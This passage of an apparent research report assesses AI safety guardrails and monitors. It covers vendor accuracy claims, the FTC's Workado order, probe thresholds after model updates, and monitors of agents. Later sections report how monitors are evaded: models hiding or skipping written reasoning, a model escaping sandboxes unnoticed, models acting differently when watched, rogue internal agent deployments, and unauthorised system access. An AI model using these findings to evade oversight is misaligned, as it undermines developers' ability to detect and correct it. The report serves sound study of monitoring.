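| Education | 2% | 44% | 4% | 84% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 80% | 47% | 90% |
| Regulation (EU AI Act) | 1% | 27% | 9% | 79% |

Most of the test lies outside the four categories that Azure AI Content Safety covers, which helps explain Microsoft's very poor results. None of those categories gives the service a reason to flag a request for help with insider trading, for example. The mismatch explains less of the social media result, since those rules do cover hate and violence, though they also cover much else. On Instagram's rules, the 19 guardrails in the study had an average F1 score of 72 for hate speech and 27 for misrepresenting one's identity. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Microsoft's service will not enforce a bank's or an employer's policy, but cannot tell from the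 table how well it detects content in its own four categories.

IBM's lead came with false positives. In messaging, Granite Guardian's F1 score was 71, well below its sensitivity, so its PPV was lower still. Amazon missed most harmful messages but was right more often when it flagged a message. Across all 19 guardrails, an average of 70% of the flags on social media content were correct. Half of the test cases were harmful, so the share of correct flags would be much lower on a platform where most posts are harmless.

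There are also two reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The dataset's labels come from the instructions given to the language model, so some examples may not break the rule they were meant to break. Two of the researchers worked for Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study, though none of the 19 guardrails was its own.

Later tests found similar gaps in coverage. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's moderation service on dangerous medical questions. Sensitivity was 46% and the false-positive rate was only 0.1%. The paper suggests using the service as an additional filter instead of the main defence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four dedicated guardrails with general-purpose language models. The guardrails raised fewer false alarms but could miss more harms of kinds their documentation doesn't cover.

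### Services that return no scores

Kang and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for Microsoft's and Amazon's guardrails because the services did not provide continuous scores. When a service misses most harmful texts, outsiders need those scores to tell whether its threshold is too high or it cannot distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The difference matters to customers because they can fix only the threshold.

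On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences, and its accuracy was 62%, barely better than guessing. But its scores ranked the sentences fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with Amazon's 0.79 on the same sentences. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. If Perspective had returned only a yes or no, the test could not have shown this.

An AUROC calculated from yes-or-no answers does not solve the problem. With a single threshold, the curve has only one point between its two ends, and the area under it is:

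AUROC = (sensitivity + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

For Amazon on ToxiGen, this gives (0.48 + 0.93) / 2, or about 0.70, which Hartmann and colleagues reported as Amazon's AUROC in 2024. The 2025 audit lists 0.70 as the accuracy and 0.79 as the AUROC. For every service on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, the AUROC in the earlier audit equals the accuracy in the later one. The earlier audit therefore seems to have used only the services' yes-or-no flags, which made most of the four services look worse at ranking than they were.

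Microsoft's four severity levels are slightly more useful to a tester than a yes-or-no output, because they allow three thresholds. But the tester can't measure how the service would perform at thresholds in between, and a customer who needs a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 may find that none of the three provides it.

### The Workado case

Universities, publishers and marketing firms buy another kind of closed detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These products do not monitor AI systems for harm, but customers choose them based on similar accuracy claims. A regulator has examined the basis for one of these claims.

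Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, and sometimes as 98.3%, from at least November 2022 until June 2024. For part of that time it sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, described the history of the claim in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. According to the complaint, the product used a model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis and published online for anyone to use.

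The students had trained the model to recognise AI-written research abstracts, using examples of which half came from human researchers and half from ChatGPT. Workado's website nevertheless said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and could recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic writing. Workado never tested the detector on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers mostly wanted to check.

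The students had done so and published the results. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC's April 2025 press release reported the sensitivity of Workado's detector on general-purpose content, 53%, as its accuracy, and quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 53% sensitivity and the complaint's 74.5% accuracy came from the same test, and half of its texts were AI-written, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, since its detector missed almost half of the AI-written texts. The complaint's comparison of 98.3% with 74.5% is the fair one for accuracy.

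The press release also attributed the 53% to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they had made the model and chosen the test data, so this was not an independent validation of the finished product. Their result was enough to refute the advertisement because Workado had relied on the same source.

The FTC issued its final order on 21 August 2025, after a 3–0 vote. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order has no fine or refund, and its main requirements are these:

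- Workado may not make any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for it.
- It must keep the test data and protocols behind each claim, along with its reasons for thinking that the data suit the expected use and a record of how it kept training and test data apart.
- It must email its subscribers, telling them that the FTC says it had no proof for the 98% figure.
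- It must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years.

The order lasts for 20 years, and each violation may cost up to $53,088. The order would catch Workado's mistake, because a company that has to justify its test data in writing could hardly defend using research abstracts to support a claim about marketing copy.

The order does much less to help customers check a claim themselves. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require third-party testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the supporting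 evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although one of its definitions still mentions the provision by name. The evidence will therefore stay in Workado's files unless the FTC asks for it.

### A vendor's comparison of four guardrails

Vendors also publish comparisons with their rivals. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, against guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and the security start-up Lakera. They used 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. All the prompts were already labelled harmful, but the researchers had people recheck them, and these reviewers judged that 166 posed no real threat.

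| Guardrail | Harmful prompts flagged (of 852) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The vendor's product narrowly came first on both measures. It wrongly flagged one fewer prompt than Amazon's and caught ten more harmful prompts than Lakera's. With so few prompts, either difference could be due to chance.

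The vendor also made the choices that determine the ranking. It decided which prompts counted as harmful, and the paper does not identify the reviewers or report whether they knew how any of the products had responded. It set the thresholds too, counting any severity above 0 as a flag for Microsoft but only high-confidence detections for Lakera. A lower threshold might have put Lakera first for sensitivity, but with more false alarms. Because the prompts were public, any of the four companies could have trained on them.

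Even so, the rivals did better in this comparison than in Kang and colleagues' test. Microsoft's service caught 84% of harmful prompts here, compared with between 0% and 13% there, and Amazon's caught 87%, compared with between 27% and 80%. The products may have improved between the two studies, but the tests also differed a great deal. Li and colleagues used many blatant requests and attacks on AI agents, and they switched on Microsoft's separate attack detector. Kang and colleagues used breaches of workplace, legal and financial rules. Microsoft's results differed by at least 70 percentage points between the two tests, while the best and worst products in the vendor's own table were only 13 points apart, so a buyer learns more from what a test contained than from how it ranked the products.

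All 166 harmless prompts came from collections of harmful ones, so they were unusually hard to classify. The false-positive rates of 10% to 15% are probably higher than a customer would see on ordinary traffic, which the study did not test.

### Vendor figures and outside results

One service, Jigsaw's Perspective, did match its published figure on one dataset. Jigsaw gives an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments. But Jigsaw had published that dataset, so the test used data the vendor had chosen, and Perspective may have trained on some of it. On the other three datasets, its AUROC was well below the published range, at 0.83, 0.74 and 0.70.

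Like Perspective, Amazon Comprehend did well on Civil Comments, with an AUROC of 0.97, but it scored at most 0.79 on the other datasets. Hartmann and colleagues suggested in their 2024 audit that Amazon had probably trained on Civil Comments, which has been public since 2019. If so, the best results in the audit are weak evidence of how well either service handles text it has not seen.

Amazon claims that Bedrock Guardrails can block "up to 88%" of harmful content, and Li and colleagues measured 87%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Amazon's figure is for content that includes images, while Li and colleagues tested only text. Kang and colleagues' lower results do not refute Amazon's claim, because "up to" gives only a maximum.

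Most of the other services had no published performance figures to compare with independent results. Hartmann and colleagues checked the documentation of all five services in their audit and found performance measures for Perspective and OpenAI, but none for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services. They did not compare OpenAI's figures with their own results. Google told customers in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Microsoft also gives no accuracy figure for its newer service, Azure AI Content Safety.

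A vendor's published figures do not always allow a fair comparison with outside tests. *SITO* (2026) is a commissioned outside test of Tuteliq, a service that screens messages for fraud and threats to children. Tuteliq's documentation is unusually frank in stating that no third party produced any of its figures and that nobody has measured the false-positive rate on harmless text. However, the documentation describes a different version of the model from the one customers were using, so a gap between its figures and an outside result could simply reflect an update.

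This makes the record quite different from that of Epic, which had given customers an AUROC for six of the seven models researchers later tested. Poor results for Microsoft's or Google's service give buyers reason to be careful, but they cannot show that the vendor exaggerated.

### Evidence for the five predictions

These tests only weakly support the prediction that vendor figures will exceed independent ones, because just two products had figures that anyone could fairly check. Workado's claim failed, and Perspective's held only on Jigsaw's own data. Two products are too few to establish an average, and Workado is unlikely to be typical because regulators investigate suspicious claims.

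Perspective's results also fit the prediction that performance will vary by more than its average shortfall from the vendor's figures. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 over the four datasets, 0.16 below the bottom of Jigsaw's range, while its best and worst results were 0.27 apart. These were research datasets, however, and traffic from four customers might be more alike.

The evidence on thresholds is stronger. Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42% in HateXplain. The false-positive rates of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also varied more than threefold between datasets, and Google's varied almost twofold. HateXplain is an extreme case, since words such as "coward" and "loser" set off many of its false alarms, and few customers' harmless posts would be as rude. Without HateXplain, Perspective's false-positive rate still ranged from 1% to 22%.

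False alarms would be a serious burden at several of these error rates. If one comment in a hundred were hateful, about four in five of Perspective's flags would be wrong at the error rates measured on Civil Comments, even though its false-positive rate was the lowest of any service on that dataset. OpenAI's result on medical questions is a partial exception. If one question in a hundred were dangerous, OpenAI's service would have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 82% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the dangerous questions. If only 100 questions in a million were dangerous, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

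Differences in definition probably matter most for Microsoft's guardrail, which Kang and colleagues tested largely on rules it does not claim to enforce. None of these studies labelled the same texts under both the vendor's policy and the buyer's, so we cannot tell from them whether a detector missed texts because the vendor's definition is narrow or because the detector is weak.

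## Experiments on alarm thresholds and changes in the monitored model

Outside testers of a commercial guardrail see its verdicts and sometimes its scores, but not how the maker set the threshold or how an update changed it. In late 2026, several teams studied monitors they had built or downloaded, which let them trace why alarms go wrong.

### How an activation probe works

A language model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every one of its layers. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, built a typical one. They took the activations at one layer, averaged them over the tokens of a prompt, and trained a logistic regression on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The probe scores a new prompt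 with this formula:

score = w · z + b

Here z is the prompt's averaged activations on a standard scale, w contains one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. The probe flags the prompt if the score reaches the threshold. To set the threshold, Shire and Kim scored at least 1,000 other harmless prompts and chose the lowest score that at most 1% of them reached.

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations. Gao found that copying the activations from one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request. But a probe's scores are meaningful only for the model whose activations it was trained on.

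### High AUROCs and poor alarms

Gao tested whether monitors with good AUROCs also give usable alarms. The monitors had to predict whether a message concerned a high-stakes situation, whether a chatbot would refuse a request, whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in data it had read, and whether a web agent would fail its task. For each of these four predictions, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that used only visible text and with a combination of the two.

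Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then ran the monitors on the test cases without further changes.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Actual false-positive rate | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
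| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions, combined | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Hidden instructions, probe averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Web agent failures, combined | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a hidden instruction. AUROC compares every harmful case with every harmless one, but a strict threshold depends only on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those few outscore nearly all the harmful cases, the AUROC falls only slightly, but the monitor catches almost none of the harmful cases.

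Monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in how many cases they catch. On high-stakes messages, the text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.940, 0.017 below the combined monitor's, but at the 5% limit it caught 38% of cases while the combined monitor caught 64%. Gao also retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet it caught more refusals at the 10% limit and raised fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse, so this is only an example of how AUROC and detection at a given limit can move in opposite directions.

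Gao set the high-stakes threshold cautiously, and a looser one would have caught some of the missed cases. Only 69 harmless cases were available for setting it, and the 95% confidence requirement pushed the actual false-positive rate well below the limit.

The number of harmless cases needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the operator puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α only if all m cases happened to fall outside the top-scoring fraction α, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping that probability to 5% requires:

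m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 59 harmless cases (m = 59), and a limit of 10% requires 29. The web agent task had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it. A limit of one false alarm in 10,000, roughly what rare harms require, would need about 30,000 harmless cases, far more than the 50 per category that Microsoft suggests as a start. Ten messages from the same task would not count as ten cases, because they are not independent.

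Even with enough calibration cases, an alarm threshold can be wrong if live traffic differs from those cases. On hidden instructions, Gao calibrated the main probe on 100 harmless cases, aiming for at most 10% false alarms, but it flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). Gao puts the chance of a count this high at 0.17% if both sets of cases came from the same population. Only the users' tasks had changed, not the model or software. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the text-only monitor's false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 3% overall.

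These tests were small. They included 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and the agent ran on a single open model. Gao also ran each hidden-instruction case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless run set off the monitor, so a system that attempts each task once should produce fewer false alarms.

### When the monitored model is updated

Shire and Kim measured what happens when a developer updates the model but leaves the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18. They set the threshold to target a false-positive rate of 1%.

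The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in a test where the AUROC fell by only 0.006. The AUROC changed by no more than that in any test. A published check for outdated probes, which looks for large drops in AUROC, raised no warning in any test.

Most of the increases came from an unusual kind of update. In eight of the 18 tests, a raw model that only continues text gave way to a version trained to follow instructions, a change that few companies would make to a chatbot already in service. The updates most like a customer's experience are the four in which a newer chat model replaced an older one:

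| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 74%, then 37% | 0.978, then 0.973 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (8B) | multiplied by 2.3 | 77%, then 84% | 0.981, then 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (7B) | almost none | 74%, then 70% | 0.979, then 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | multiplied by 1.2 | 73%, then 74% | 0.978, then 0.977 |

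Two of the four updates therefore left the threshold roughly where it should be. The Mistral update is the most worrying, because staff would notice many new alarms but might take a sudden drop as good news. Here the drop meant that the probe was catching half as many harmful prompts. Shire and Kim warn against generalising from this one case.

The cause is mostly a shift in the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them reach it. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by one standard deviation, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the average, and about 9% of harmless prompts reach it. Shire and Kim used this bell-curve model but allowed the spread of scores to change as well as the average. It matched the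 actual change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of their 63 measurements in the second half of the study, and in 77% of those where the rate had clearly changed.

Training meant to make a model safer moved the threshold's false-positive rate further from its target than general training did. The rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after Shire and Kim trained a model further on general instructions, and by a factor of roughly 5 to 14 after training on safety data. Each figure comes from one training run per dataset, at three lengths of training.

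Anyone with access to the model's activations can easily reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from their scores. This needed no new labels and brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests where they tried it. It did not always restore detection. In the test with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to resemble live traffic, or the new threshold will be wrong too.

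The right threshold changed here even though the prompts stayed the same. The sepsis model also needed different thresholds at different hospitals, but those hospitals had different patients.

### Checking a closed guardrail's verdicts

A customer of a closed guardrail can see only the texts it checks and its verdicts, and privacy rules may stop the customer's staff from reading the texts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether another AI could check the verdicts instead. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells guardrails. They used three guardrails that anyone can download as stand-ins for closed products, and 13 public datasets covering harmful requests, attempts to manipulate an AI and ordinary harmless text.

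The checker, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, saw the text, the guardrail's verdict and ten labelled examples from datasets other than the one under test. The last column shows how accurate the verdicts would be if the customer reversed every one GPT-5.4 rejected. It gives a range because the researchers tried three ways of instructing the checker.

| Guardrail | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct verdicts | Correct after the check |
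|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 41% | 10% | 58% | 82–84% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 54% | 7% | 68% | 76–79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 51% | 6% | 69% | 81–83% |

The improvement is large, but it comes from getting a second opinion from a much bigger model. Checking a yes-or-no verdict means classifying the text, so the customer could have asked GPT-5.4 to classify it directly. With Qwen3Guard, the check raised accuracy on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

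Faulkner and colleagues also trained smaller checkers to estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict is correct. A customer willing to accept a 10% error rate could have kept the 24% to 36% of verdicts rated most likely to be correct, depending on the guardrail, and sent the rest for another check. But the estimated probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points or more on average, so a customer could use such a checker to choose which verdicts to review, but not to estimate the guardrail's accuracy on the customer's own traffic. Estimating that accuracy still requires people to label some of the traffic.

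Some customers cannot let even another AI read the text. For them, the researchers tested a checker that saw only a scrambled numerical representation of each text. It improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

### Monitors that review an agent's work

Guardrails mostly judge short texts, while a monitor of an AI agent may have to read hours of work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models monitoring programming agents could find decisions that the user should check, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. These decisions need not be harmful, so the results are better evidence of how well monitors follow long tasks than of how well they detect misuse.

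Sun and colleagues used three kinds of case. In one, the user's instructions left out an important requirement. In another, the researchers changed a program's behavior without making its existing tests fail. The third came from real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each test had 50 cases with such a decision and 50 without.

The monitors read either the raw material or a version that grouped the evidence by the agent's actions. Each cell gives the sensitivity, then the false-positive rate.

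| Monitor and input | Missing requirement | Changed program | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 64% / 28% | 84% / 52% | 90% / 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw | 76% / 22% | 86% / 38% | 50% / 40% |
| Kimi K3, grouped | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 70% / 24% | 72% / 24% | 46% / 36% |
| GLM-5.3, grouped | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

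On real sessions with raw input, no monitor was much better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, and the other two flagged cases with a questionable decision only 10 percentage points more often than cases without one. All three did clearly better on the cases the researchers constructed. With 50 cases per group, each percentage could be off by 10 points or more, but for most monitors the gap between real and constructed cases is larger than that.

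Grouping the evidence helped, especially for GLM-5.3. Even so, if one in ten real sessions contained a decision worth checking, only about 27% of that monitor's alarms would be correct.

Most failures occurred even though the monitors had the relevant information. In a separate test, the monitors had to describe the decision and point to the evidence. The text they read contained the relevant events in every failure on real sessions and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures on constructed cases. Longer sessions probably worsened performance. With raw input, the monitors cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of real sessions and 42% of the longest third.

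In the real sessions, a case counts as positive only if a user noticed a problem and complained. The test therefore cannot count problems that users missed or did not report, just as the sepsis studies could not count patients whose illness no doctor had recognised.

### Changes in what the monitor can read

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often have another model read this reasoning along with the first model's actions. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the first model is doing, and developers can accidentally make it less revealing.

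If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to stop taking shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them. In the second case, a monitor that read only the reasoning would raise fewer alarms, which would look like progress, but it would miss more of the shortcuts.

Ordinary progress in AI may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) warned that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Better base models could solve more problems without writing anything down, and some kinds of training gave models more control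 over their reasoning. OpenAI calls measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar changes when it tested models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.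 AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It asked models to break out of sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The 45% figure is the better measure of the monitor because there is nothing to catch when a model refuses. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

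There is also some evidence that models adapt to being monitored, which would make a monitor's measured sensitivity less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could look harmless in them and behave differently in use.

AISI is similarly cautious about its own monitoring. To reduce false alarms, it repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating. It also estimated how much cheating the monitor missed, using examples that people had found by hand, but it still reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

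### From open monitors to commercial ones

The experiments are better evidence of how commercial monitors can fail than of how often they do, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed product. Probes are in commercial use, however. Shire and Kim cite work by Google researchers that informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. Any vendor that keeps a probe's threshold fixed while the model changes risks the shift that Shire and Kim measured. A company that controls both the model and the probe, as Reflection AI does, can reset the threshold before each release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

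Guardrails that read text, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, are less exposed to this problem because replacing the chatbot does not change the guardrail, although the new chatbot's replies may be harder to judge. But the vendor can shift the scores by updating the guardrail. A customer could detect this by running the same few thousand harmless texts through the service each month and counting how many it flags.

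These results are the most direct support for the prediction about thresholds, but part of that support concerns updates to one model, and the prediction is about differences between customers. Gao's hidden-instruction test is closer to the prediction because only the users' tasks changed. The false-positive rate in that test was 1.9 to 2 times the intended limit, which is not decisive because it is close to the factor of two that would separate a stable threshold from an unstable one.

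The evidence also supports the prediction that false alarms will limit monitors even where AUROC holds up. If only 100 in a million messages were high-stakes, Gao's best monitor for them would catch 64 and raise about 6,600 false alarms. A cheap second check could still make such a monitor practical, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that a second model can correct many mistakes. But Faulkner and colleagues did not report how many false alarms the second model removed on realistic traffic, where nearly all texts are harmless.

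Qwen3Guard provides the closest thing to a test of a vendor's figure. Its developers reported an average F1 of about 86 on English prompts in either mode, but Faulkner and colleagues found that it missed 46% of harmful texts. However, four of their 13 datasets consist of instructions hidden in other material, and a guardrail for harmful content may not be designed to flag these. The discrepancy could therefore be as easily explained by a difference in what counted as harmful as by an inflated vendor figure.

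## Outside reviews of monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies also build monitors that they never sell. They use these monitors on their own AI agents, which now do a good deal of the companies' engineering, and cite them as a reason to believe that their models are safe. Outsiders cannot query the monitors, so the public knows about them only from the companies and the few reviewers given access. One reviewer is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

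### Four companies and their internal agents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

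METR considered what harmful things the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

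The reassuring half of that conclusion seems to depend more on the agents' limits than on the monitors' effectiveness. METR found the agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents than at programming, and expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

METR reported that the monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Their sensitivity can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many instances they missed. METR learned about the monitoring systems partly from the companies. Companies had also privately reported some of the incidents it studied, and they could report only incidents they had noticed.

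URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary of the full report, puts the monitors' catch rate above 80% in artificial scenarios. Even if that figure is right, it means little without a false-positive rate, and invented misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* reports that reviewers who worked inside Anthropic and later OpenAI, for three weeks each, found gaps in the companies' monitoring.

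METR was more positive about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It thought they were likely to work because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR based this partly on measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and partly on information about the models' internal design, which showed that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable, a claim METR had to take largely on trust. The finding may not last, because the newer models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested later in 2026 had less need to write out their reasoning.

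### Monitors that were not running

A monitor catches nothing in work it never reads. If harmful acts are spread evenly across a company's AI use, the share it catches is:

share caught = share of work monitored × sensitivity

A monitor with 90% sensitivity that reads 70% of the work would catch 63% of harmful acts, or fewer if the unread work is the riskiest.

Anthropic has disclosed two failures of coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in the first, guardrails meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Their sensitivity on those chats was therefore zero, however accurate they were elsewhere. Hospitals can have similar gaps. In the 2019 study of five hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did not run in the emergency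 departments.

An outside review led Anthropic to discover the second failure. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

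Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own monitoring, but finding the four incidents again is a weak test. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Even if it had not, a search that finds 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The search also looked back for one kind of incident, so its result does not apply to the monitors Anthropic runs on its agents day to day.

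### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company thought its models were safe as of 15 July. The part on misalignment, which means AI acting on aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the problems it knows about should do little harm, and that severe hidden problems are unlikely. Monitoring serves mostly as a further line of defence, supporting the claim that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model did misbehave. An appendix describes automated monitors that review agents' work afterwards and measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and checks on new code. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

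METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

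The distinction matters to anyone who takes the rating as evidence that the monitors work. A model that cannot yet cause a catastrophe will not cause one even under a bad monitor. Similarly, data from patients who were already getting antibiotics could not show the value of a sepsis alert.

According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR objected to the benchmark Anthropic had used to measure how well its models could act covertly. METR thought the benchmark was a poor proxy for a model's ability to get past Anthropic's own monitoring, because it left out methods that models had since used in real incidents. Some of those incidents also appeared to involve a kind of severe, situation-dependent misbehaviour that Anthropic had called unlikely.

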